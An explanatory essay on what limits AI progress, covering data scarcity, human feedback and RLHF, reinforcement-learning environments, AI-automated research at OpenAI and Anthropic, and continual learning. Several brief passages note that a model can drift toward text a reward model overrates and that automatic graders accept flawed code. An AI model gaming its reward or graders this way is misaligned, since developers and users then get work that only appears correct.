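People become generally intelligent with far less text than any of these models use. Patel assumes that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimates that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and calls the difference close to a millionfold. That is true only at the top of his range, since a millionfold difference would take 200 trillion tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many as a person gets, and Olmo 3's 5.5 trillion is 27,500 times as many.

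One objection to this comparison of sample efficiency between people and models is that it counts only words. By a rough estimate, a child's eyes send the brain about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12, some 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens of text. If all sensory data counts, children may get more data than language models do. Patel replies that blind and deaf people lack much of this data but are just as intelligent. That suggests no single sense provides the data that matters, but experience outside language may still be important, since blind and deaf people still touch, move and act.

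People also start with more than a random network does. Patel argues that evolution cannot have trained the brain the way pretraining trains a model, because the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. The genome is too small to hold most of what people know, but evolution could still have provided a better learning method or a useful starting structure. People also learn new skills quickly because of what they learned earlier in life. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised objects such as ladders and monsters in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise them. The time people needed to finish the game rose from under two minutes to over 20.

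Pretrained models can learn quickly too. A language model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after one example, although it normally loses this knowledge when the conversation ends. It is therefore unfair to compare an adult's driving lessons with the whole training of a self-driving car. But Patel points out that even pretrained models, unlike educated people, need huge numbers of examples to master many new professional skills.

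The brain's size might also help, since it has perhaps 100 trillion connections and larger networks need less data to reach the same loss. In the Chinchilla formula, though, the parameter and data terms are separate, which limits the saving. If a developer has divided compute optimally and then makes the network infinitely large, it can reach the same loss with

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

times less data. This is about 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones, a little less than the factor of ten that Patel gives. For Olmo 3, which is small for its amount of data, the saving would be about 27-fold. Neither figure is close to the size of the gap. If the formula holds, larger networks of the current kind cannot make up the difference.

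We can describe the same gap as a shortage of data or as a learning algorithm that learns too little from each token, because lowering B in the Chinchilla formula reduces the loss just as adding tokens does. With the corrected constants, a better algorithm would have to make B about 52 times smaller to make up for 50,000 times less data.

The two descriptions lead to different remedies, though, which researchers can test separately. In the experiment with old and new datasets, changing the data produced large gains. Kim and colleagues kept the data fixed and improved the method, which made training about five times as data-efficient. They used 200 million tokens, about as much language as Patel says a person gets by adulthood. Their improvement is useful, but it closes only a small part of the gap with human learning.

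### Would a better algorithm end the shortage?

Davidson accepts that current training methods need too much data to automate the whole economy, but he does not expect developers to keep using them. In his scenario, AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve their own software at an accelerating rate, without needing more chips. He calls this a software intelligence explosion. One result would be a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. AI could then learn most jobs from an amount of data already practical to collect. For example, 1,000 people in an occupation recording their work for four months would produce over 300 years of experience.

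Such efficient learning is possible, because humans do it. Davidson also argues that learning algorithms transfer between subjects much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's method can be used to train a network for either game. Researchers developed the transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robots. An algorithm that AI systems invent by practising on digital tasks could therefore also work on physical ones. Davidson suggests several ways to achieve efficient learning, including better pretraining, synthetic data, learning within a conversation and entirely new methods.

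He thinks the research itself would not need much more data, because developers can reuse the same datasets in every experiment. He bases this partly on past software progress, which he defines as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data. But if much of that progress came from better data, as he thinks plausible, it is weaker evidence that algorithms can become much more efficient on their own. He admits it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved.

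Davidson does expect new inventions to create a temporary shortage of training data. AI systems understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and examples of it. If an AI system invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it, and a few AI-written papers will not be enough for systems that learn slowly. They would first have to generate a large and varied set of examples. Davidson thinks this would slow each stage of progress by a similar proportion, so stages that would have taken four months and then one month might take six months and then one and a half. Progress would still accelerate, but if each new method were harder to learn than the last, the delays could grow and progress might not accelerate.

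One reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that AI systems may need human-like sample efficiency to start a software intelligence explosion, rather than only gaining it as a result, because judgement about which research to pursue has to keep up with a changing field. Davidson thinks AI systems could match human researchers before then, because their speed, knowledge and numbers would make up for slower learning. No experiment has yet settled which of them is right.

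Reed objects that for most tasks the relevant data does not exist, and that no algorithm, however efficient, can learn from nothing. There are many books about running a company but few detailed records of what managers do at each step. Programming is an exception, because code is both the record of the work and the product. For many other jobs, training on existing text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary without any games.

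Reed doesn't think simulations would fill the gap either. A simulator needs a way to judge success, and proxies can be misleading. He cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code changes that automatic grading accepted on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. In business and politics, success also depends on how millions of people will respond, which often nobody knows until they respond. He applies the same argument to inventing a general learning algorithm inside a data centre, because the inventors would need a realistic range of problems to test it on.

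Davidson proposes developing an algorithm on some digital tasks and then testing it on very different ones, such as unfamiliar games, accounting software and government IT systems, along with a few real-world tasks. That would help with Reed's last point, although success on varied software would not guarantee success at work that depends on people. Like Reed, Davidson expects AI to need real-world data for most jobs. They disagree mainly about how much data it would need and how soon it could learn those jobs. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Reed told Transformer that even recording every employee at the chipmaker TSMC might take months, and that the first attempt to use the recordings would probably fail.

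The delay would depend partly on who owns the data. A company may refuse to share records of its work if they would help its competitors. Davidson suggests that an AI developer could train a separate model for each company and promise not to use it elsewhere, although he acknowledges that companies might not trust the promise. With separate models, learning would also be slower than if the companies pooled their data, and even an algorithm as efficient as a person's would learn some jobs one employer at a time.

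## How much does AI still depend on human input?

Much of the data that developers lack exists only as skill in people's heads, so data is often scarce because too few people can supply it. People contribute to AI systems by writing the material that models learn from, demonstrating and rating answers, building practice tasks and the graders that score them, and doing the research.

Writing is the largest human contribution to AI by volume, but most of it is already done. Olmo 3 was trained on trillions of tokens that people had written mostly for other reasons, and later models can be trained on the same text. Developers still need people to produce demonstrations, ratings, tasks and research, though how many depends on how well software can do this work instead.

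### How ratings become a reward

The best-known early example of training a language model on human judgement is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the method. GPT-3 only continued text, so it might respond to a request for an explanation with a list of similar requests. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help correct this. It first trained the model on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts.

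People could not rank every answer the model would write during training, so the team trained another network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. It gives each answer a score r, and two scores imply a probability that a person would prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the contractor preferred A is 73%. The loss is −log of the probability given to the answer the contractor preferred, which is 0.31 if that was A and 1.31 if it was B. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so a small amount of human work provides many examples.

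In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model took the contractors' place and scored each answer that the language model wrote. The reward was

r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

where p_new is the probability that the language model now gives to the answer, p_old is the probability it gave before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model scores highly and people would dislike.

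Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training even the largest InstructGPT on demonstrations and with reinforcement learning took under 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Judged by the contractors' preferences, a little human input improved the answers more than a hundredfold increase in parameters did. But the contractors were rating how well the models did what they were asked, and the small model had no more knowledge than the large one. Ratings are also limited by the raters' judgment. Two contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time, and someone who cannot tell a correct proof from a faulty one may reward whichever looks more convincing.

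### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, needed neither demonstrations nor ratings. Its network takes in a position and gives a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network. The share of simulations that tried each move, π, is usually a better guide than the network's first guess. When the game ends with result z, training lowers

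(z − v)² − Σ π log p

and a small extra term discourages large parameters. The first part makes the forecast more accurate, and the second teaches the network to choose the moves that the search favoured. A better network then makes the search better, which produces better data for the next round.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training. A person playing nonstop, at an hour a game, would need about 5,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero had mastered chess after four hours, according to Transformer.

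AlphaZero could learn chess without human examples or ratings because the rules are exact, so a program can work out every legal move and the position it leads to. Simulated games are also easy to generate, and the result of each one is certain, whereas InstructGPT's raters often disagreed. People still had to define the task, supply the rules, design the network and the search, and choose the training settings.

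### Building tasks for models to practise

Developers now try to give language models some of the same advantages by building reinforcement learning environments, each with a starting situation, tools, a task and a grader. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how a company might build one for making presentations. The company would clone PowerPoint, then hire consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the slides. Coding environments can rely more on existing records. A data company buys a software project's history, restores the code as it was before the engineers fixed a bug, and tests whether the model can fix it too.

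In one common training method, the model attempts the same task many times, and the algorithm compares each score with the average. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts pass, and that a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The average is 0.25, so the algorithm makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and the steps in the failed attempts less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If all the attempts pass or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. As models improve, they pass every attempt at more of the tasks, so somebody has to build harder ones.

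Experts help grade results that no program can judge. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, a doctor who once taught emergency medicine at Stanford. She writes medical questions from the patient's or the doctor's point of view and corrects answers that are misleading or unsafe. Experts at Mercor, the company she works with, agree on a rubric with others in their field and use it to grade the model's responses.

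Developers would need fewer environments if skills learned in one carried over to others. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at the data company Scale AI says that some skills do carry over but that there are "fundamental limitations". Scale AI sells such training work, so it benefits if developers believe that carryover is limited.

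### Why tasks must be repeatable

Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that a task must be "grindable" as well as reliably graded. A task is grindable if many copies of a model can attempt it in a simulator that developers can reset and replay. His example is computer use, in which a model operates websites and programs as a person would. Patel wrote that progress had been much slower there than in coding, even though it is often easy to check whether a model has ordered the right item. Developers can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying to use its checkout.

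Developers can build copies of websites and office programs instead, but Patel says this still takes a lot of labour. He adds that pretraining includes less high-quality visual data and that video quickly fills models' context windows, so repeatability may explain only part of the slow progress. He expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate copies itself.

It is harder to create practice tasks that teach AI models to win elections or run companies. Suppose one business strategy succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%. Telling them apart reliably would take roughly 1,600 attempts with each, by a standard statistical calculation. That is feasible in a simulator, but not with real companies that take years to succeed or fail. People manage with far fewer attempts because they learn more from each one. Patel considers it an open question whether training on enough repeatable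 tasks would give models general skills that work in these fields too.

### What developers pay for expertise

AI companies' spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute, according to Transformer. Gold cites an estimate by the research firm PitchBook that the industry supplying expert feedback is worth at least $17 billion. That estimate may not be comparable with the figure for data spending, since an industry's worth can mean its annual sales or the value of its companies.

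*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information, based on a financial document, that Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier and more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from developers of large AI models. Mercor pays around two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be roughly $400 million in six months.

More of the money is going to reinforcement learning. Kantrowitz reports that it made up over half of Scale AI's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. ChinaTalk puts American companies' data sales to Chinese AI laboratories at about half a billion dollars, including sales of reinforcement learning environments.

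Developers spend much less on expertise than on chips, but expertise may still be harder to increase. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits this work. His company needs specialists who can devise attacks on AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. McIntyre has a commercial reason to stress how scarce they are, but in a small field, higher pay may only move the same specialists between companies.

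### How much of the research does AI do?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for AI that does clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take an experienced researcher several days. By mid-August, coding agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work in the research organisation. Measured in hours, AI therefore did most of the work, but high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

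OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, a November update, estimates how often agents complete tasks on their own. From March to October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work. The table combines figures from the update with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published by the Russian technology site iXBT.

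| Type of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The low rate for building environments matters for Patel's argument because he expects AI to take over that work. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's specialists also said that people came up with most of the key ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. However, one pretraining specialist credited an agent with important ideas.

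All of these figures come from OpenAI. For the September report, an AI system judged whether the agents had succeeded. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers gave agents different work, which makes the trend harder to interpret. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

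In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark tasks are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Some of the gap arises because METR measures how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. Real research tasks are also messier than tasks a program can grade.

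AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a clearer result from an outside test in July 2026. Agents received the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive directions but abandoned them after tests on poor or artificial data, and they left over half of one budget unspent. The test covered only two cases, and reviewers who know that AI wrote a paper may judge it more harshly or prefer their own approach.

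### Faster progress with people still in charge

AI can speed up research a lot without replacing researchers. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant.

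In informal polls, employees gave much higher estimates, saying the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's report that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. For example, in a Cobb–Douglas function where code has an exponent of one-third, eight times as much code doubles output if other work stays the same. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's analysis.

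Outsiders cannot check most of METR's findings because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their AI development too. Naam also cites an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, in which greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

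If AI does account for most of the speedup, human judgement may become more of a bottleneck, because the parts of research that AI does not speed up take a growing share of the time (Amdahl's law). OpenAI also expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become important limits on progress.

### Going beyond human work

Even if AI took over research entirely, it would still start with skills learned from human work. In the Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson gives two reasons why this dependence would slow later progress.

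The first is what Davidson calls the human-quality ceiling. Companies pay former bankers to build financial models for AI to learn from, and they turn existing software into training tasks. Both methods capture skill that people already have. To get data better than the best human work, AI would have to produce it itself, for example by thinking for a long time to create a better demonstration than any it has seen, which would use a lot of compute. If much of what looks like past algorithmic progress came from better data, forecasts that extend the trend may therefore predict progress that is too fast, and Davidson includes his own among them.

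Davidson's other argument is that there would be no human literature on new techniques, a problem the previous section described for a replacement for the transformer. New programming languages and ways of organising research would also make existing environments less useful. He expects this problem to begin around when AI alone could make as much research progress as people alone. AI would have reached that level partly by working fast, running in large numbers and drawing on extensive human writing about current methods. It could fall below that level again when working with methods it had invented. Developers could avoid unfamiliar techniques, but that would rule out some of the best ideas.

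Davidson still expects the two problems to slow progress rather than stop it. Setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it, so people and AI can build tasks whose solutions are better than any they could write themselves. For new techniques, better learning methods would eventually remove the need for a large stock of examples. He would be surprised if the two problems more than doubled the time a software intelligence explosion takes.

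AlphaZero supports the claim that training data can surpass human work, since its later games were better than any in the human record. But it could use the rules of chess to determine who had won. A program can similarly check mathematical proofs, but nobody can reliably score a new research direction when it is first proposed. In the test with unpublished papers, the agents' own reviews found many of the faults that the experts later raised, which fits Davidson's view that checking is easier than solving. However, the agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so finding the faults did not lead to better papers.

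Davidson's claim that progress would keep accelerating assumes, as the previous section noted, that the two problems lengthen each stage by a similar factor. If that factor grew fast enough from stage to stage, the acceleration would stop. If each stage would otherwise take half as long as the one before, the factor would have to double every time to cancel the acceleration. If each would otherwise take 80% as long, growth of 25% per stage would be enough. Davidson has no measurements of how the factor would change.

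Davidson points out that data in many fields is already close to the best human level, so human limits may have little effect if software progress in those fields has not slowed. Anthropic's faster progress is some evidence for this, but the benchmarks used to measure it mostly test tasks with answers that are easy to check, where human limits should matter least. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of major limits from data, compute or algorithms on Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the review.

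## Do current networks and training methods lack something essential?

More data, compute and expert help can improve only the abilities that a training method can produce. Some researchers think general intelligence needs an ability that current methods cannot produce. If they are right, the bottleneck is the network or the training algorithm.

The claim that current networks and training methods lack something essential is stronger than the claim that today's models do something badly. It means that an ability would still be missing if developers trained the same kinds of network in the same ways with far more data and compute. The Chinchilla formula, which predicts that loss approaches a floor as parameters and tokens increase, cannot settle whether this is true. Even at that floor, if a model's parameters never change after training, they would hold no information about what a user told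 it last week. Whether this counts as a missing ability depends on whether something other than the parameters, such as written notes, can do the same job.

### What might be missing

The most common candidate is continual learning, the ability to learn from experience after deployment and retain it without losing earlier skills. Developers stop changing a model's parameters when they release it, so it starts each job without experience from earlier ones. Dwarkesh Patel notes that new employees often take six months to become worth their pay, because they have to learn how the organisation works and which mistakes to avoid. He adds that AI laboratories spend 30–50% of their compute running models for users, and that none of this experience improves the models. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agrees that the lack of continual learning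 is a major bottleneck. Sutskever has also said that models generalise much worse than people do, though his company, Safe Superintelligence, has not published a remedy.

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, make a broader argument in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. They start from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains other agents, so whatever an agent knows is a rough approximation. The most useful approximation suits the part of the world the agent is in, and the agent can get it only by continuing to learn there. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet.

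Sutton and Javed also think that other people's examples cannot replace experience. If Javed moved his tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to pronounce "Paris", a different sound would come out, so Javed has to discover for himself which movements work. This argument is weaker for language models, because their output is the same kind of thing as the text they imitate. They also already learn from their own attempts during reinforcement learning. Javed would reply that people choose the tasks and build the simulators, and that the learning stops once people start using the model. He wants agents to learn their own simulators and correct them when they are wrong. In OaK, the design Sutton proposes, every component keeps learning and the agent continually creates its own abstractions for planning (Amii, *The OaK Architecture*, 2025). Sutton said that no system yet learns a model of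 its world and then plans with it. DeepMind's MuZero did this for chess, Go and Atari games in 2019, so the claim needs Javed's qualification that the model must be built on abstractions the system found for itself.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack an adequate model of the physical world. Predicting every word or pixel wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns a scene into a list of numbers. A second network predicts the list for a later scene, and training reduces the difference between this prediction and the list the encoder produces for that scene. As a result, the encoder tends to keep what is predictable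 and discard the rest. It could also eliminate the difference by giving every scene the same list, so training needs a safeguard against that.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned from over a million hours of video and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To move an object, a robot using the model predicted the results of possible actions as lists of numbers, then chose the action whose list was closest to that of a picture of the goal. It succeeded 65–80% of the time when picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar settings. These tasks were short, but LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes similar models will eventually handle more abstract plans.

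LeCun has also argued that writing one token at a time makes errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of ruining the answer, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 0.1% and 10,000 tokens, the probability of a correct answer is about 0.005%. Yet reasoning models often give correct answers after writing this much, because they can notice a mistake and go back, so most errors don't ruin the answer.

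The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that networks need explicit symbols, meaning variables and rules that apply to anything a variable can stand for. One of his early examples was a network trained to copy binary numbers, all of them even, so that the last digit was always 0. A person who has seen these examples will copy 1111 correctly, but a simple network will produce 1110, because training never required its last output to be 1. Training it on more even numbers would not help. Marcus proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that store facts and follow exact rules.

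A transformer uses the same parameters at every position and can learn to copy, so this particular failure does not apply to it. Marcus argued in 2025 that models which write and run code are already neurosymbolic, and that their success supports his position. He may be right, but the missing part would then be ordinary software, which developers have already added.

### Why new learning damages old skills

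Developers could keep training a model on each user's conversations, but this risks catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new suddenly destroys earlier knowledge. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks over 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

A model with two parameters is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model predicts how many days a delivery will take:

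days = w₁ × parcel + w₂ × island

Each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. From mainland parcels, which take one day, the model has learned w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It is then trained on an island parcel that took three days, for which it had predicted one. Both inputs are 1 for this parcel, so the usual training algorithm divides the correction equally and adds 1 to each parameter. The model now predicts three days for the island, but two for the mainland.

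The model could have fitted both facts perfectly with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, but training on only the new example does not favor those values over others that fit it. Pretraining avoids the problem by mixing many subjects in every batch, and developers who update a model often mix old data with the new. This works, but every update then requires processing old data again. A single conversation also provides very little new data compared with the old.

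Sutton's remedy is to give every parameter its own step size, which sets how much the parameter changes in response to an error. With step sizes of 0.05 for w₁ and 0.95 for w₂, the island parcel would change the parameters to 1.1 and 1.9. The prediction for the island would then be exactly right and the prediction for the mainland only slightly wrong. AdamW, the standard training algorithm, already adapts the change for each parameter, but it does so based on the size of recent corrections, not on whether the parameter holds knowledge worth protecting. Sutton and Javed want the system to learn the step sizes from experience. Javed told Sequoia Capital that this probably could not be added to an existing model, so somebody would have to train a new one from scratch.

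In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Google's Titans design (2024) has a similar division. A small memory network updates its parameters as it processes input, with larger updates for more surprising input, while the main network stays fixed.

### Experiments on lasting learning

Jessy Lin and colleagues tested a related approach in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025). Their language model had a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which were active for any token. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots that those facts used much more than ordinary pretraining text did. They compared this with updating the whole model and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of extra ones. The table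 shows how much each method lowered the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a test of general knowledge, for about the same amount of new learning.

| Method of learning new facts | Fall in score on old knowledge |
|---|---|
| Updating all parameters | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Updating selected memory slots | 11% |

These large differences suggest that forgetting depends heavily on the method. But the model was much smaller than the leading ones, and learning facts may be easier than learning a job. Lin has since co-founded Engram, a company that works on this problem. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, she says that understanding new contexts, rather than raw intelligence, is now the bottleneck to making models more useful.

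Forgetting also depends on the type of training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models trained on a new task by reinforcement learning forgot much less than models that improved equally on it by imitating correct answers. Models forgot more when training moved their probabilities on the new task further from the original values. Reinforcement learning moves them less because it strengthens answers the model already gives, whereas imitation can pull the model towards answers it would never have written.

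Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade attempts, and most jobs don't provide one. Patel favours on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a more experienced copy of itself. Suppose a model has spent a week working on a company's software and found that the tests need an unusual command. With a record of that week in its context, it gives the command a probability of 90%, while a fresh copy gives it 5%. The fresh copy attempts a task, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the experienced copy's. An attempt of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 comparisons, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning might provide a single reward. But the method can only preserve what the model learned during the week. It also gives poor guidance once the fresh copy has made a mistake that the experienced one would have avoided.

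Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of this in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), using a model that could see a worked example to train the same model without it. Models trained this way did better on new tasks and forgot less than models that imitated the examples. One model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. An employee picks up far more skills in a year, but the experiment is evidence against the idea that current networks cannot accumulate skills at all.

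Networks that keep training can lose the ability to learn new tasks, besides forgetting old ones. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of tasks, each to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Its accuracy was up to 89% on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backprop, kept the network able to learn by regularly replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. Sutton mentions the algorithm when he says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", but the experiment mainly supports it as a cure for the loss of learning ability. The step sizes that he hopes will prevent forgetting still need to be tested at the scale of a large language model.

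Some commercial products do learn from use. The code editor Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data from over 400 million requests a day, all for the same task of predicting which edit the programmer will accept. Javed points out that someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. Patel makes the same point about individual jobs, so the continual-learning problem is partly the sample-efficiency problem.

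Patel also suggests that a model could use compute to make up for scarce experience, by building simulations of its work and practising in them. EfficientZero, a 2021 program, would probably beat a novice after two hours each on an unfamiliar Atari game, because it plays dozens of imagined steps for every real one. The idea is speculative, as Patel says, because a workplace is much harder to simulate than an Atari game.

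### Can notes and long contexts do the same job?

A model does learn within a conversation, because attention lets it use everything in its context window, the text it can take into account at once. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together work like learning on the job, without changing the model's parameters.

At Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour, six months of work (about 1,000 hours) comes to two million words, or perhaps 2.7 million tokens, which is not far above the one to two million that several models already accept. But an hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a video record of everything on an employee's screen for six months would take around a billion.

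Memory is the main constraint. Meta's Llama 3 70B stores 320 kilobytes for every token in its context. Its parameters take up 140 gigabytes and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which works out to 0.075 bits per token. Patel calculates that a token in context takes about 35 million times as much storage as a token in training. At 320 kilobytes each, 2.7 million tokens would need about 860 gigabytes, six times as much as the model itself, and a billion would need 320 terabytes. Newer designs store much less per token, and Patel doubts that architecture is the real obstacle. His deeper objection is that people learn by compressing experience into general lessons rather than by keeping a complete record, and these lessons help them in situations the record does not cover.

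Written summaries are compressed too, but some skills are hard to write down. Patel compares the method to a series of students who each try the saxophone once and leave notes for the next. Notes can work extremely well for tasks with clear rules. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that a cheaper model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 96.42 on 25 puzzle games using manuals written by GPT-5.6, against a human baseline of 95.4. The manuals probably worked partly as walkthroughs, because GPT-5.6 had already played the same games. The result also comes from a company that makes software for AI agents.

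Many people in the industry think this will be enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might not be as difficult as it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Transformer also quotes Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, who expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more modest claim that models could transform the world without continual learning. That could be true even if Patel is right about general intelligence. A model that consults good notes may meet OpenAI's economic definition of AGI, while a definition based on human abilities may require more.

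### Scoring ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure what is missing in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they took ten broad abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence based on many psychological tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% would mean AGI.

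| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' measure of general intelligence, but it still scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. They describe this as a form of amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant bottleneck. They treat long context windows and searches of external documents as ways of hiding the weakness, so the zero assumes that notes do not count as memory.

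The total also depends on the rule for combining ability scores. Adding them up treats the abilities as perfect substitutes, so a system that is strong at mathematics but has no lasting memory could still score 90%. Under the minimum rule, which takes the lowest ability score as the total, GPT-5 would score zero, as GPT-4 did. Neither extreme is plausible, since models without lasting memory do a lot of useful work but cannot do everything a person can. A better rule would need evidence about how far one ability can make up for another in real jobs, which the tests don't provide.

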